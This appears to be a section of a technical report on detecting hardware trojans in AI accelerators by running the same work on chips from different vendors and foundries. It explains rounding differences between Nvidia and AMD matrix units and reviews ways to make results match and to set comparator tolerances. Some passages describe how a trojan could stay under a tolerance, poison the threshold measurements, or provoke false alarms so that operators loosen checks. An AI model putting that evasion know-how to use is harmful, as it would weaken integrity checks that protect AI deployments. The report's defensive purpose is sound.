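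Pairing chips that have different designs and come from different foundries guards against trojans inserted by either a designer or a foundry. Rebellions and Nvidia chips are one such pair, and the reported Anthropic chip would form another with any TSMC-made accelerator. The chips in each pair would still share design tools and some licensed blocks.

Shayan and colleagues suggest two cheaper measures for buyers who cannot avoid a shared supplier. The first is to send the same inputs to both chips in a different order, so that a trojan waiting for a particular sequence would activate in only one of them. An AI company could do this easily by shuffling users' requests before they reach the second machine, but it would not stop a trojan like HAMLOCK's, which reacts to a single picture. The second is to restart the chips regularly, which would interfere with triggers that count time.

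The other measure is to pair a chip with a larger one that can do the same job as well as others. An attacker who wants one trojan to work in both can only use inputs that the two have in common, so the trigger becomes less rare and testers are more likely to find it. In one example, pairing an 8-bit arithmetic circuit with a 12-bit one improves the odds of hitting the trigger by chance from 1 in 2²³³ to 1 in 2⁶⁰. This helps little in practice, because a tester trying a billion inputs a second would still need more than 30 years to try 2⁶⁰ of them.

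### Accidental flaws that reached several vendors

No one has publicly reported the same trojan in two vendors' accelerators, so the closest evidence comes from accidents. Three kinds of accident are especially useful because they had different causes.

In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs that did not clear a small working memory between programs. One program could read what another had left behind, and on an AMD GPU this was enough to reconstruct a chatbot's replies. The researchers found the flaw in some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but not in those from Nvidia, Intel and Arm. In six of the 21 possible pairs of these companies, both had the flaw.

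Trail of Bits suggested that Nvidia's GPUs may have been unaffected because researchers had found similar problems in them years earlier. If so, they differed from the other vendors' chips partly because Nvidia had already corrected the mistake. A buyer gets some benefit from pairing vendors with different histories, even when their designs are based on similar ideas.

Spectre and Meltdown, which became public in January 2018, exploited speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by predicting which instructions it will need and running them early. This can leave traces of secret data. Spectre affected processors from Intel and AMD as well as many of Arm's designs. Meltdown affected most Intel processors and a few of Arm's, but not AMD's. The companies shared a weakness because they had all adopted the same idea, not because they had bought a faulty circuit from the same supplier.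 Knight and Leveson's students similarly made the same mistakes while working separately.

Flaws in management firmware spread more simply, through shared code. The American company AMI sells firmware for management controllers to many server makers. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that attackers were exploiting a flaw in this firmware that let them bypass the login. Servers from several competing brands, including HPE and Asus, had the flaw because they all used AMI's code.

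The firmware case is the best guide to sabotage, because a trojan in a shared component would reach every product that contains it, just as an error does. Accidents like Spectre probably overstate how often separate companies would have the same trojan, because they come from shared ideas. Two teams that read the same textbooks may make the same mistake, but they will not add the same malicious circuit by chance.

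Accidental flaws like those in AMI's firmware also understate the danger, because an attacker might deliberately choose a supplier whose products reach as many brands as possible. Nor can the public record be used to estimate how common shared trojans are. Once researchers find a flaw in one vendor's product, they look for it in others, so shared flaws are more likely to become known than shared trojans, which their makers try to hide.

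LeftoverLocals, Spectre and Meltdown leaked data but did not change the results of computations, so a comparator would not have detected them, even if it checked an affected chip against an unaffected one. They are evidence of how flaws spread between vendors, but they provide little evidence of how often two chips would produce the same wrong answer.

### Pairing Chinese and Western chips

A Huawei accelerator and an American one appear to be the most independent pair available. They have different designers and foundries, and Huawei also makes its own host processors, network equipment and compiler. The governments they are exposed to are also rivals.

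Huawei's chips used to be less separate. When the research firm TechInsights took apart samples of the Ascend 910C, an earlier model, it found computing silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. The TSMC silicon had reached Huawei through an intermediary despite US export controls. Newer models probably depend less on foreign parts, but Huawei does not disclose its suppliers. A buyer would have to open samples from each batch to be sure where the parts came from, and even then could not identify the software Huawei used to design the chips.

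The law is a larger obstacle for most Western companies. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips without permission could break export rules, because Huawei had probably used American software or equipment to produce the chips. If the department is right, that is also evidence that the supply chains overlap.

Trade in the other direction is restricted too. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a license to export AMD's MI308, an accelerator for the Chinese market. *What Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. told the SEC could break it* reports that this led to about $800 million in charges for AMD, part of which it later reversed. Chinese authorities have also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, so a buyer may be unable to get a pair of chips that was legal a year earlier.

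A slow chip can still check a faster one's work, as long as the answers are not needed immediately. Huawei rates the Ascend 950PR at one petaflop, or a million billion operations a second, for 8-bit arithmetic, while Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra can do about five. Repeating all the work of 1,000 Nvidia chips would therefore take around 5,000 of Huawei's, if both ran equally efficiently. Repeating a random 1% of it would take only about 50.

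Distrust of a vendor is harder to get around, because the second chip also receives the users' questions and the model's weights. A comparison works even if the buyer trusts neither vendor, provided that the two do not collude, but an American AI company would probably not load its most valuable model onto Huawei hardware to check Nvidia's chips for trojans. It could compare the chips only on models whose weights are already public, using test questions that contain no private data. That would still test the Nvidia chips, but it would miss a trojan designed to activate only when the chip runs the company's secret model.

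Chinese companies are better placed to use this pair. They can buy Ascend chips legally, many already own Nvidia hardware, and their government has publicly alleged that Nvidia's H20 has a back door. A company that takes the allegation seriously could run the same open-weight model on both chips and compare the answers. The comparison could expose a trojan that changes results, but not the tracking that the government alleged.

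For a Western buyer, pairing a TSMC-made accelerator with a Samsung-made one is more realistic. Both are legal to own, and an attacker would need access to companies in both Taiwan and South Korea. The two countries are close partners of the United States, so the pair offers less protection against the American government than a Chinese chip would. It still offers more protection than two TSMC-made chips against almost any other attacker, particularly if the buyer also asks for memory from different suppliers and uses a different make of host processor in each server.

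## Why do chips from different vendors give different numbers, and can they be made to agree exactly?

Healthy accelerators from different vendors rarely return identical bits, mainly because they round numbers at different points in a calculation. The comparator therefore cannot treat every difference as an error. Some of the differences come from software, which a buyer can change, and the rest come from the circuits.

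### Rounding and the order of addition

Accelerators do most of their arithmetic on floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example with three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but a three-digit format rounds it to 1,250. Later additions start from the rounded value, so the order of the additions can change the total.

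*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the order of addition can change the result, using a common 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Suppose a chip has to add 65,504, −65,504 and 1. If it adds the two large numbers first, they cancel and the total is 1. If it adds −65,504 and 1 first, the exact result is −65,503, which the format cannot represent. The chip rounds this to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives a total of 0.

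Each output of a matrix multiplication is a dot product, which the chip computes by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the products, often thousands of them. Even a short sum can change with the order of addition. Thinking Machines added eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the true answer of zero.

Such small differences can still change what a chatbot writes. If two candidates for the next word have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can decide between them, and the rest of the reply follows from that choice. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model. Changing the number of requests processed together, the number of GPUs or the GPU generation shifted the model's accuracy by up to 9 percentage points and its answer length by thousands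 of tokens (words or parts of words).

### What software decides

A kernel is a program that does one job on a GPU, such as adding up a long list of numbers. Because a GPU has many cores working at once, a kernel may divide a long sum among them and then combine the partial sums. According to Yang and colleagues, the order of addition affects the final bits more than anything else in a kernel. The precision of the partial sums also matters, as does whether the kernel rounds after each multiplication or only after the following addition. Many developers leave these choices to a library such as Nvidia's cuBLAS, which is closed-source and picks a kernel based on the size of the matrices.

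The size of the matrices depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server handles together. When the batch is small, a kernel may split each sum among more cores to keep them busy. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

Thinking Machines repeated one multiplication a thousand times on the same GPU and got the same bits every time. But when the company multiplied one row of numbers alone instead of with 2,047 other rows, that row's results changed by up to 1,669. That change is small compared with the individual products, which were as large as a million and mostly canceled out.

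Kernels that always add in the same order solve this problem. Yang and colleagues report that Thinking Machines' version slows matrix multiplication by about 20%. They also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model repeatable, with matrix multiplication that was usually as fast as the standard method.

This makes a chip's results repeatable, but it doesn't make them match those from another vendor's chip. Thinking Machines points out that a different GPU or a different version of PyTorch may still give different results. Even a driver update can change the results, so a buyer who wants exact comparisons has to freeze the software on both machines.

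### What the circuits decide

Software decides when to call the matrix unit, but it cannot change how the unit adds. Vendors do not publish the details, and no standard specifies them. Researchers at the University of Leeds worked them out by feeding the units carefully chosen numbers and examining the results. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) covers eleven Nvidia GPUs, and *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) covers three generations of AMD GPUs.

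Most of these units add several products at once. They find the largest product, shift the others so that their binary points line up with it, and drop any bits that fall too far to the right. They then add what is left and convert the total to a 32-bit number. The chips differ in how many bits they keep, how many products they add at once and how they round the total.

A short sum shows the effect:

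1 + 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵

The dot product of (1, 2⁻¹², 2⁻¹²) and (1, 2⁻¹², 2⁻¹³) is exactly 1 + 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵, but two matrix units can return different results for it. The 32-bit format has 23 binary places for numbers just above 1, so the next number it can represent after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. The two small terms are a half and a quarter of that step, which makes three quarters together. A unit that adds exactly and then rounds to the nearest number the format can represent therefore returns 1 + 2⁻²³, while a unit that drops everything beyond the 23rd place returns 1.

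AMD's MI100 adds exactly and returns 1 + 2⁻²³. Nvidia's V100, A100, H100 and B200 all return 1, according to the rules Khattak and Mikaitis found, but they lose the small terms at different stages. The V100 drops both before adding. The A100 keeps one more place, so it loses only the quarter step at first. The H100 and B200 keep both terms while adding, but then cut off the total at the 23rd place instead of rounding to the nearest number.

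On AMD's later chips, the result depends on each number's position in the sum. If all three terms are new products, the MI300X drops the quarter step, leaving a total exactly halfway between two representable numbers, which the tie rule rounds to 1. If the 1 is already in the running total, the MI300X adds the two small products together first and returns 1 + 2⁻²³. The MI250 adds in pairs and rounds after each addition, so it returns 1 when the 1 is paired with a small product and 1 + 2⁻²³ when the small products are paired with each other.

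The table is for 16-bit inputs (in the FP16 format) and a 32-bit result.

| GPU | Products added at once | Binary places kept for products | Rounding of the total | Result of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 4 | 23 | Cut off | 1 |
| Nvidia A100 | 8 | 24 | Cut off | 1 |
| Nvidia H100 and B200 | 16 | 25 | Cut off | 1 |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | All | To nearest | 1 + 2⁻²³ |
| AMD MI250 | 4, in pairs | 23 | To nearest, after each addition | Either |
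| AMD MI300X | 8 | 24 | To nearest | Either |

Nvidia's generations agree on this sum but differ on some others. If a program adds 1 and four products each equal to 2⁻²⁵, the exact answer is 1 + 2⁻²³. The A100 drops all four small products and returns 1, while the H100 keeps them and returns the exact answer.

Differences can be much larger when big numbers cancel. In *MMA-Sim*, a Microsoft study, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated 2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001 using the MI300X's 16-bit instructions. The chip returned −0.25 because it rounds the small negative number down, away from zero, when aligning it with the large ones. A unit that rounds toward zero at that point, as Nvidia's do, returns 0.

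With 8-bit inputs, the H100 keeps 13 binary places, while the B200 keeps 25. DeepSeek found that the lower precision noticeably harmed training on the H100's generation of chips, so it moved some of the additions to the GPU's ordinary cores.

The chips also disagree at the extremes of the number range. The MI250 replaces the smallest 16-bit values with zero, which PyTorch's developers warn can stop training from converging. The MI100, the MI300X and Nvidia's chips keep these values. If a product reaches 2¹²⁸ and another product cancels it, Nvidia's units and the MI100 return 0, while the MI250 and MI300X treat both products as infinite and return an error value.

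### Pairs that already match

Khattak and colleagues conclude that software cannot make different matrix units give identical results. This is true of the 8-bit and 16-bit floating-point formats that most AI models use, but Xie and colleagues found that Nvidia's and AMD's 64-bit matrix instructions both add one product at a time using standard operations. Two programs that call these instructions in the same order should therefore get the same bits from either vendor. However, 64-bit arithmetic is slow on AI chips. Nvidia rates the A100's matrix units at 312 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers and 19.5 trillion for 64-bit ones.

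Some chip models from the same vendor also match in the usual formats. For example, the H100 and B200 treat 16-bit inputs identically, so a buyer who fixed the order of operations could compare their outputs exactly.

Khattak and Mikaitis found that the matrix units in the A100 and the much smaller A2 behave identically, except that the A2 has no 64-bit mode. TSMC made the A100 and Samsung made the A2, so a buyer who owns both could rerun a sample of the A100's work on the A2 and check for an exact match, to look for a trojan that one foundry added. This wouldn't detect a trojan that Nvidia's designers put into both chips.

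### Fixing the order in ordinary arithmetic

Accelerators from different vendors can also agree if they avoid their matrix units. The general-purpose cores in GPUs usually follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, when working with 32-bit numbers. The standard specifies the result of each addition and multiplication, so two chips that do the same operations in the same order get the same bits.

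*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes RepOps, a software library that uses this principle. The researchers work for Gensyn, a company that wants to let customers check outsourced AI training. RepOps lets a GPU calculate many dot products at once but adds the products within each one in a fixed order. It also includes its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines, which ordinary libraries may calculate differently on different chips.

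The table gives the extra running time compared with PyTorch's usual 32-bit kernels. Llama is Meta's family of language models.

| GPU | Model | Running the model | Training or fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia T4 | Llama, 1 billion parameters | 218% | 374% |
| Nvidia A100 (40 GB) | Llama, 1 billion parameters | 58% | 67% |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 98% | 126% |

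The slowdown would be larger than these figures for most AI companies, which normally use the chips' matrix units and 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Badash and colleagues report that the matrix units of the A100 and H100 are at least ten times as fast as the ordinary cores for some calculations. If a company gives up that tenfold speedup and the work then takes 58% longer, the total time is about 16 times as long. The slowdown is smaller when the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory, as it often does while a chatbot writes a reply, but 32-bit weights still take twice as long to read as 16-bit ones.

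Arun and colleagues measured these slowdowns only on single Nvidia GPUs. They also provide a demo in which some Llama models give the same results on a CPU and a GPU. RepOps' GPU code is written in Nvidia's programming language, so someone would have to rewrite it for AMD chips before using it to compare them with Nvidia's. A company that spreads a model over several GPUs would also have to make the GPUs combine their results in a fixed order.

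It might still be possible to use the matrix units on AMD's chips. Khattak and colleagues found that AMD's 32-bit matrix instructions add one product at a time in standard arithmetic, much as RepOps does. If Nvidia's ordinary cores added the products in the same order and rounded at the same points, the two chips' results should match exactly, though this would need testing.

If a company serves its users with the matrix units and uses RepOps only for checks, the checks will miss any trojan in the matrix units, because RepOps doesn't use them. To close this gap, the company has to use RepOps for its normal work too and accept the slowdown all the time.

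### Integer arithmetic

Integers avoid the problem because adding them does not require rounding. Many matrix units can multiply 8-bit integers and add the products in a 32-bit total. No product is larger than 16,384, so the total can hold more than 130,000 products without overflowing. Within that limit, any two correctly working chips must return the same total, whatever their vendors and whatever order they add in.

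The most efficient way to use this is to convert a model's weights and intermediate values to 8-bit integers. Many companies already do this to save memory, and it need not slow the chip down. The conversion changes the model slightly, but both chips run the same changed model. The other steps, such as exponentials, usually remain in floating-point and would need something like RepOps. They account for a small share of the arithmetic, so slowing them down would reduce overall speed much less than giving up the matrix units.

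A company that needs more precision can use the Ozaki scheme, which splits each number into 8-bit pieces. For instance, 12,345 splits into 96 and 57, because it equals 96 × 128 + 57. Multiplying two numbers of this size takes four small multiplications, one for each combination of pieces. Yang and colleagues estimate that the scheme takes several times the normal amount of computation.

The scheme runs on GPUs' integer matrix units, and people mostly use it to get high-precision results from low-precision hardware. Nobody appears to have published a test that uses it to compare two vendors' chips on a whole AI model. In principle it is a better check than RepOps because it still uses the matrix units. But a chip may have separate circuits for integers and floating-point numbers, so the company would again have to use the same number format for its normal work as for its checks.

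### Simulating one vendor's chip on another

A company can leave the main chip unchanged and check its results on a different machine that emulates the chip's matrix unit in software. The main chip then runs at full speed, and only the checking is slow.

Accuracy is harder to establish than with RepOps or integers, because the software has to copy an undocumented circuit. The Leeds researchers built a model of each unit, gave the model and the real chip the same random inputs, and investigated every mismatch. They had to revise the model for the MI300 series four times. The last mismatch was a single wrong result in 1.25 million sets of inputs. The final model then matched the hardware bit for bit on 10 million sets for each of three formats and 20 million for the 8-bit formats. The models of AMD's two older generations matched on a million sets per test.

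Khattak and colleagues calculate that after 10 million matches, they can be 99.9999% certain that the model is wrong on fewer than 1.4 in a million such inputs. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 4.3 billion steps of 16 products each, so even an error rate at that limit would mean almost 6,000 wrong steps. The true rate may well be zero, but the random tests alone can't establish that.

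Other studies give much stronger evidence. Hawkeye, software by Badash and colleagues, reproduced whole multiplications of this size bit for bit on a CPU, for three generations of Nvidia GPU. Xie and colleagues matched the results of nine GPUs, seven from Nvidia and two from AMD, on over a million random sets of inputs per instruction. Khattak and colleagues found an error in the Microsoft paper's written description of the MI300X, but the paper's published code agrees with Khattak's model.

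The simulations are very slow. The Leeds model, written in MATLAB, took about 13 minutes to run a million steps, so the 4.3 billion steps would take 39 days. An A100 can do them in less than a millisecond. The Leeds researchers plan to move their code to C, a faster language. Xie and colleagues wrote theirs in Python and do not report its speed. Another vendor's accelerator could run many steps at once on its ordinary cores, but it would need several instructions to imitate each multiplication, and those cores are already much slower than a matrix unit. It could easily be a hundred times slower than the chip it was checking.

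The checker also has to know the order in which the main chip's software combined the steps. Yang and colleagues worked out this order for cuBLAS and wrote kernels that matched its output bit for bit on three recent Nvidia products, apart from a bug they found in cuBLAS. The published simulators do not cover Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend, and the Leeds team had no access to the generation that includes AMD's MI355X.

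A simulator copied from a chip with a trojan would probably not include the trojan, since random inputs would almost never activate a well-made trigger, and so the researchers would have recorded only the unit's normal behavior.

Simulation is most useful for settling disagreements between chips. A company could run both vendors' accelerators at full speed, accept small differences between their results, and simulate only the suspicious ones. If it has saved the inputs to a suspicious dot product of 4,096 products, the simulation takes 256 steps, or about a fifth of a second even in MATLAB. If the simulated result matches the chip's in every bit, the chip did that calculation normally. Otherwise, rounding cannot explain the difference, and the company can repeat the calculation on the suspect chip.

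## How large a difference should raise an alarm, and what could a trojan hide below it?

A comparator that checks one vendor's chip against another's needs a tolerance, the largest difference it accepts as ordinary rounding. If the tolerance is too small, healthy chips will cause constant alarms, but if it is too large, a trojan can act unnoticed. The right tolerance depends on which numbers the comparator compares.

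### Where to compare

The comparator can check the intermediate tensors, the arrays of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. It can also check the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token, or the raw scores behind them. The simplest option is to check only the generated tokens.

These options involve very different amounts of data. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, each layer passes on 4,096 numbers per token, or about 8 kilobytes in a 16-bit format. The scores for all of the roughly 128,000 possible next tokens take about 256 kilobytes, while the chosen token takes only a few bytes. Comparing intermediate tensors shows where an error began, while comparing tokens shows whether it changed the answer.

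*Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (Fuadi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of how much healthy chips differ. The researchers ran four open models on an Nvidia A100 and an AMD MI210, always choosing the highest-scoring token. The table shows how well the two chips agreed, with the typical difference given as a root mean square calculated from the paper's figures.

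| Model | Scores equal in every bit | Typical difference between scores | Same top five tokens in the same order | Identical replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 8B | 9.3% | 0.54 | 66.5% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 0.07 | 80.3% | 16.4% |
| OLMoE | 14.2% | 0.15 | 69.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5.6% | 0.12 | 66.8% | 0.8% |

The last column implies a false-alarm rate, though Fuadi and colleagues do not report one. A comparator that required identical replies would have raised a false alarm on 6.5% of Jais's replies and more than 99% of Qwen's. Jais's rate was low mainly because its replies averaged 12.5 tokens, while OLMoE's ran to 1,024. The typical difference between scores was about seven times as large for Jais as for Llama, so a buyer has to set the tolerance separately for each model.

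### How a near-tie changes the whole reply

A language model chooses each new token based partly on its own earlier output. Suppose chip A gives "quick" a score of 18.125 and "fast" a score of 18, while rounding on chip B swaps the two scores. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighboring numbers of this size are 0.125 apart, so each score differs between the chips by the smallest possible step. Chip A outputs "quick", chip B outputs "fast", and the two chips then continue different texts.

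Such a split can be unlikely at any one token. If the chance is the same at every token, OLMoE's result corresponds to about one split per thousand tokens.

Engineers met this difficulty in N-version programming. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that when programs compare numbers of limited precision, nobody can guarantee that they will reach the same decisions. Suppose a controller should open a valve at 100 degrees, and two correct programs calculate 99.9999 and 100.0001. Only the second opens the valve. Rounding to the nearest degree solves this case but moves the problem to 99.5 degrees.

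Choosing the highest-scoring token is a comparison of this kind. OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE make many more, because each layer chooses which of several subnetworks, called experts, will process a token. Fuadi and colleagues found that the two chips' choices agreed 99.5% of the time in OLMoE's first layer. When the chips choose different experts, the token passes through different weights, and the resulting difference may be much larger than the rounding that caused it.

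*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) suggests a fixed rule for near-ties, such as taking whichever token comes first alphabetically. But the chips can disagree about what counts as a near-tie. If the limit is a gap of 0.1, one chip may calculate 0.0999 and apply the rule while the other calculates 0.1001 and doesn't, so they may still choose different tokens.

### Giving both chips the same text

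A better solution is to give chip B the text that chip A has already generated. At each position, chip B calculates which token it would have chosen given the user's prompt and chip A's reply up to that point. A near-tie between tokens then causes one mismatch instead of changing the rest of the reply. Chip B can also process all the positions at once, which *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) estimates is often three to five times as fast as generating the text.

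Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so the two chips must also use the same random numbers. In the method Karvonen and colleagues studied, the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If both machines start from the same seed, they add the same numbers. More than 98% of tokens matched in the researchers' tests when the machines shared a seed.

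When the chips choose different tokens, the comparator can measure the gap between those tokens' totals on one chip. Suppose chip A writes "safe", while chip B's totals are 14.3 for "unsafe" and 14.2 for "safe". The gap is only 0.1, so rounding could explain the mismatch. If chip B's total for "safe" were 6, the gap would be 8.3, and rounding would be a very unlikely explanation.

The comparator has to check every position, because a trojan may need to change only one token. After chip A wrongly outputs "safe", chip B may produce the same tokens for the rest of the reply, because the wrong word is now part of its prefix.

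### Worst-case and measured tolerances

Programmers often choose a tolerance by habit, and it can be too loose. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes faulty GPU programs that passed a test partly because the test's tolerance was larger than the error. In *KernelAudit* (2026), between 52% and 67% of the programs that various tests accepted were faulty by the study's own standard.

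Yao and colleagues designed TAO, a more careful approach, for customers who rent computing power from strangers and want to check the results on different hardware. TAO gives every operation in a model, such as a matrix multiplication, its own tolerance, which it calculates in two ways.

The first is a worst-case bound. When a chip adds numbers *x*ᵢ one after another, the rounding error is at most

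*γ* × Σ|*x*ᵢ|, where *γ* = *ku* / (1 − *ku*)

Here *k* is the number of additions and *u* is the largest relative error from a single rounding, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. If a chip adds 4,096 numbers whose sizes total 100, the error is at most about 0.024. Reaching that limit would require nearly every rounding to go in the same direction. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go up or down, most of them cancel, and *γ* is about 4*u*√*k*. The bound then falls to about 0.0015 and holds with probability at least 99.93%.

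The other way to set the threshold is by measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four kinds of GPU. For each operation, they recorded the whole spread of differences between GPUs, from the 1st percentile to the maximum, and tripled the figures as a safety margin. Under these limits, only a few numbers in a tensor may differ by the largest permitted amount, so an attacker cannot make every number wrong by that much.

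For language models, the measured thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case bounds. Yao and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knew the model and the thresholds and tried to make the model choose a wrong label or token without exceeding them. They sorted the wrong answers into five groups by how close each was to being chosen. The table gives the success rate for the group in which the attacker succeeded most often.

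| Tolerance | BERT-large (text) | ResNet-152 (images) | Qwen3-8B (chatbot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Worst-case bound, independent errors | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Worst-case bound, no such assumption | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |

The measured thresholds also caused no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs, but this only shows with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is below about 0.3%. A service that checked a million answers a day could still have up to 3,000 false alarms daily.

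After an alarm, TAO narrows the dispute to a single operation. The two sides divide the model into consecutive parts and find the first part whose output differs by more than its threshold. Everything before that part matched closely enough, so they accept its input as correct, divide it again and repeat the search. Splitting in two each time takes 11 to 13 rounds for models with one to five thousand operations. The challenger does between 0.4 and 1.2 times the arithmetic of running the model once.

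A buyer of two vendors' chips who has saved the intermediate tensors could use the same search to find the one operation worth simulating.

All four GPUs tested in TAO were Nvidia's, so its measured thresholds don't show how far a healthy AMD chip or TPU may differ. Yao and colleagues expect the method to work on other accelerators after new measurements. TAO's worst-case bounds assume that chips round to the nearest number, but Nvidia's matrix units cut off the extra digits in 16-bit formats, which can double the error of a single step. Cutting off digits also tends to push errors in the same direction, so they cancel less than the tighter bound assumes.

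The tests also used 32-bit numbers. Most companies use 16-bit or smaller formats, whose coarser rounding makes healthy chips differ more. Thresholds measured in those formats would probably be wider and let an attacker hide larger errors.

An attacker could also exploit the measurements used to set the thresholds. A trojan that constantly added small errors would make the thresholds too wide, which would let it hide larger errors later. A buyer can reduce this risk by including a trusted CPU in the measurements and investigating any chip that differs from the others unusually often.

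### How often healthy chips raise an alarm

Exact comparison fails even between two generations of Nvidia GPU. In *EigenAI* (2026), software designed to be repeatable gave identical results on two H100 machines every time, but results from an A100 and an H100 never matched.

Karvonen and colleagues instead combined many gaps between tokens and set the alarm so that 1% of honest batches would trigger it. They wanted to catch providers who secretly cut costs, for example by storing a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16. Their test detected this almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

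Mixing honest hardware made detection harder. When the accepted results for one model came from both A100s and H200s, the basic test could no longer reliably detect a small change in randomness, or a bug that picked one of the top two tokens blindly 1% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues also tested short fingerprints of the intermediate tensors. To detect the 8-bit change with high reliability in this model, they needed 0.28 bytes per token when an H200 checked another H200, but 7.25 bytes, about 26 times as much, when it checked an A100. They did not test another vendor's chips, which could easily differ more.

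A test based on averages is also poorly suited to detecting trojans. A provider who cuts costs affects every answer, but a trojan may change one token in a million replies, which would barely change the average. A buyer should therefore also look at the largest gap in each reply. Karvonen and colleagues found that giving more weight to rare, large gaps restored their test's ability to detect the rare bug.

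A 1% false-alarm rate would be far too high if every alarm stopped the service. At a million batches a day, it would produce 10,000 false alarms daily, and almost certainly few or no real ones. The rate is more reasonable if an alarm only starts a closer check, such as TAO's search followed by a simulation.

Using higher precision on both chips can reduce false alarms. Fuadi and colleagues found that 98.4% of OLMoE's replies were identical when both vendors' chips used 32-bit arithmetic, compared with 34.4% in bfloat16. On the AMD chip, 32-bit arithmetic took 1.24 times as long as bfloat16 for OLMoE and 3.15 times as long for Jais. Switching only one chip to 32-bit did not help OLMoE, because the two chips then rounded differently.

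*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) tested a narrower check, in which a protected processor verifies part of the GPU's work using a tolerance measured on clean GPU runs. The check caught every error the researchers inserted and rejected no clean run. The errors were simulated, however, and a change within the tolerance would still pass.

Comparing overall accuracy is a much weaker check. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that most models were about equally accurate on Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI300X. One exception was DeepSeek V3.1, which was 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate on the AMD chip in one setting. It also invented answers 14.4% of the time there, compared with 6.4% to 8.4% on Nvidia's. Nothing suggests a trojan, but the difference in accuracy is larger than the 0.9-point difference caused by the mildest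 version of FINN-Tro, the trojan that Ahmed and colleagues built.

### Alarms that an outsider can provoke

An attacker may be able to cause false alarms without touching either chip. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, showed that one can construct images that the same model labels differently depending on which numerical library does the arithmetic. They studied six widely used libraries, including ones from Intel, Nvidia and Apple. Ordinary inputs can cause false alarms too. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) found that the order of additions alone can change a label when an input is close to the boundary between two classes.

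These studies are good evidence that someone could deliberately trigger false alarms in a comparator between two vendors' accelerators, although they did not test one. If the system halts whenever two labels differ, anyone who can submit such images may be able to stop it. Repeated false alarms could also lead the operator to widen the tolerance or ignore the comparator, which would help an attacker who has a trojan in place.

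Comparing scores instead of labels removes much of this risk. The chips label such an image differently because two of its scores are almost equal, but both chips still produce similar scores. The comparator can recognize the near-tie and send the image to a person or a slower check. BIFOLD, Möller's institute in Berlin, also describes a defense that adds a little noise derived from a secret key. The noise makes it harder to aim an input at the exact point where the libraries disagree, though Möller's colleague Konrad Rieck says the weakness "cannot be easily eliminated".

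### Voting on results that are only roughly equal

With three chips, a tolerance also allows two chips to match the third without matching each other. If the tolerance is 0.10 and chips A, B and C return 1.00, 1.08 and 1.16, then B matches both A and C, but A and C differ by 0.16. This can't happen when matching requires exact equality.

The voter's decision can then depend on arbitrary design details. If it accepts the first pair that agrees and releases that pair's first result, it may return 1.00 or 1.16 depending on which pair it checks first. A trojan in C could use this to make the voter release a result almost two tolerances away from A's.

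Taking the middle value, as the Boeing 777 does, is safer for a single number, but tokens have no middle value. A tensor has thousands of numbers, and taking the middle value of each one separately could produce a combination that no chip calculated.

When comparing whole results, the voter can release B's result if A and C disagree. This rule assumes that the tolerance is wide enough that healthy chips never exceed it, and that at most one of the three chips is faulty. The faulty chip must then be A or C, so B is healthy. If the tolerance is too tight, the voter may blame a healthy chip, and if two chips have trojans, B may be one of them.

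### What a trojan could do within the tolerance

A trojan like HAMLOCK makes an image classifier return the attacker's label. Unless that label and the correct one were already nearly tied, a clean chip's scores will be very different from the compromised chip's, and almost any sensible tolerance will expose the trojan. A more careful attacker would try to keep every difference as small as those caused by ordinary rounding.

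Yao and colleagues' results suggest that if every operation has a tight, measured threshold, it is hard for a trojan to change a model's answer without exceeding one. Even at the widest threshold setting, failed attacks closed only about 12% of the gap to the wrong answer on average, and much less for BERT-large.

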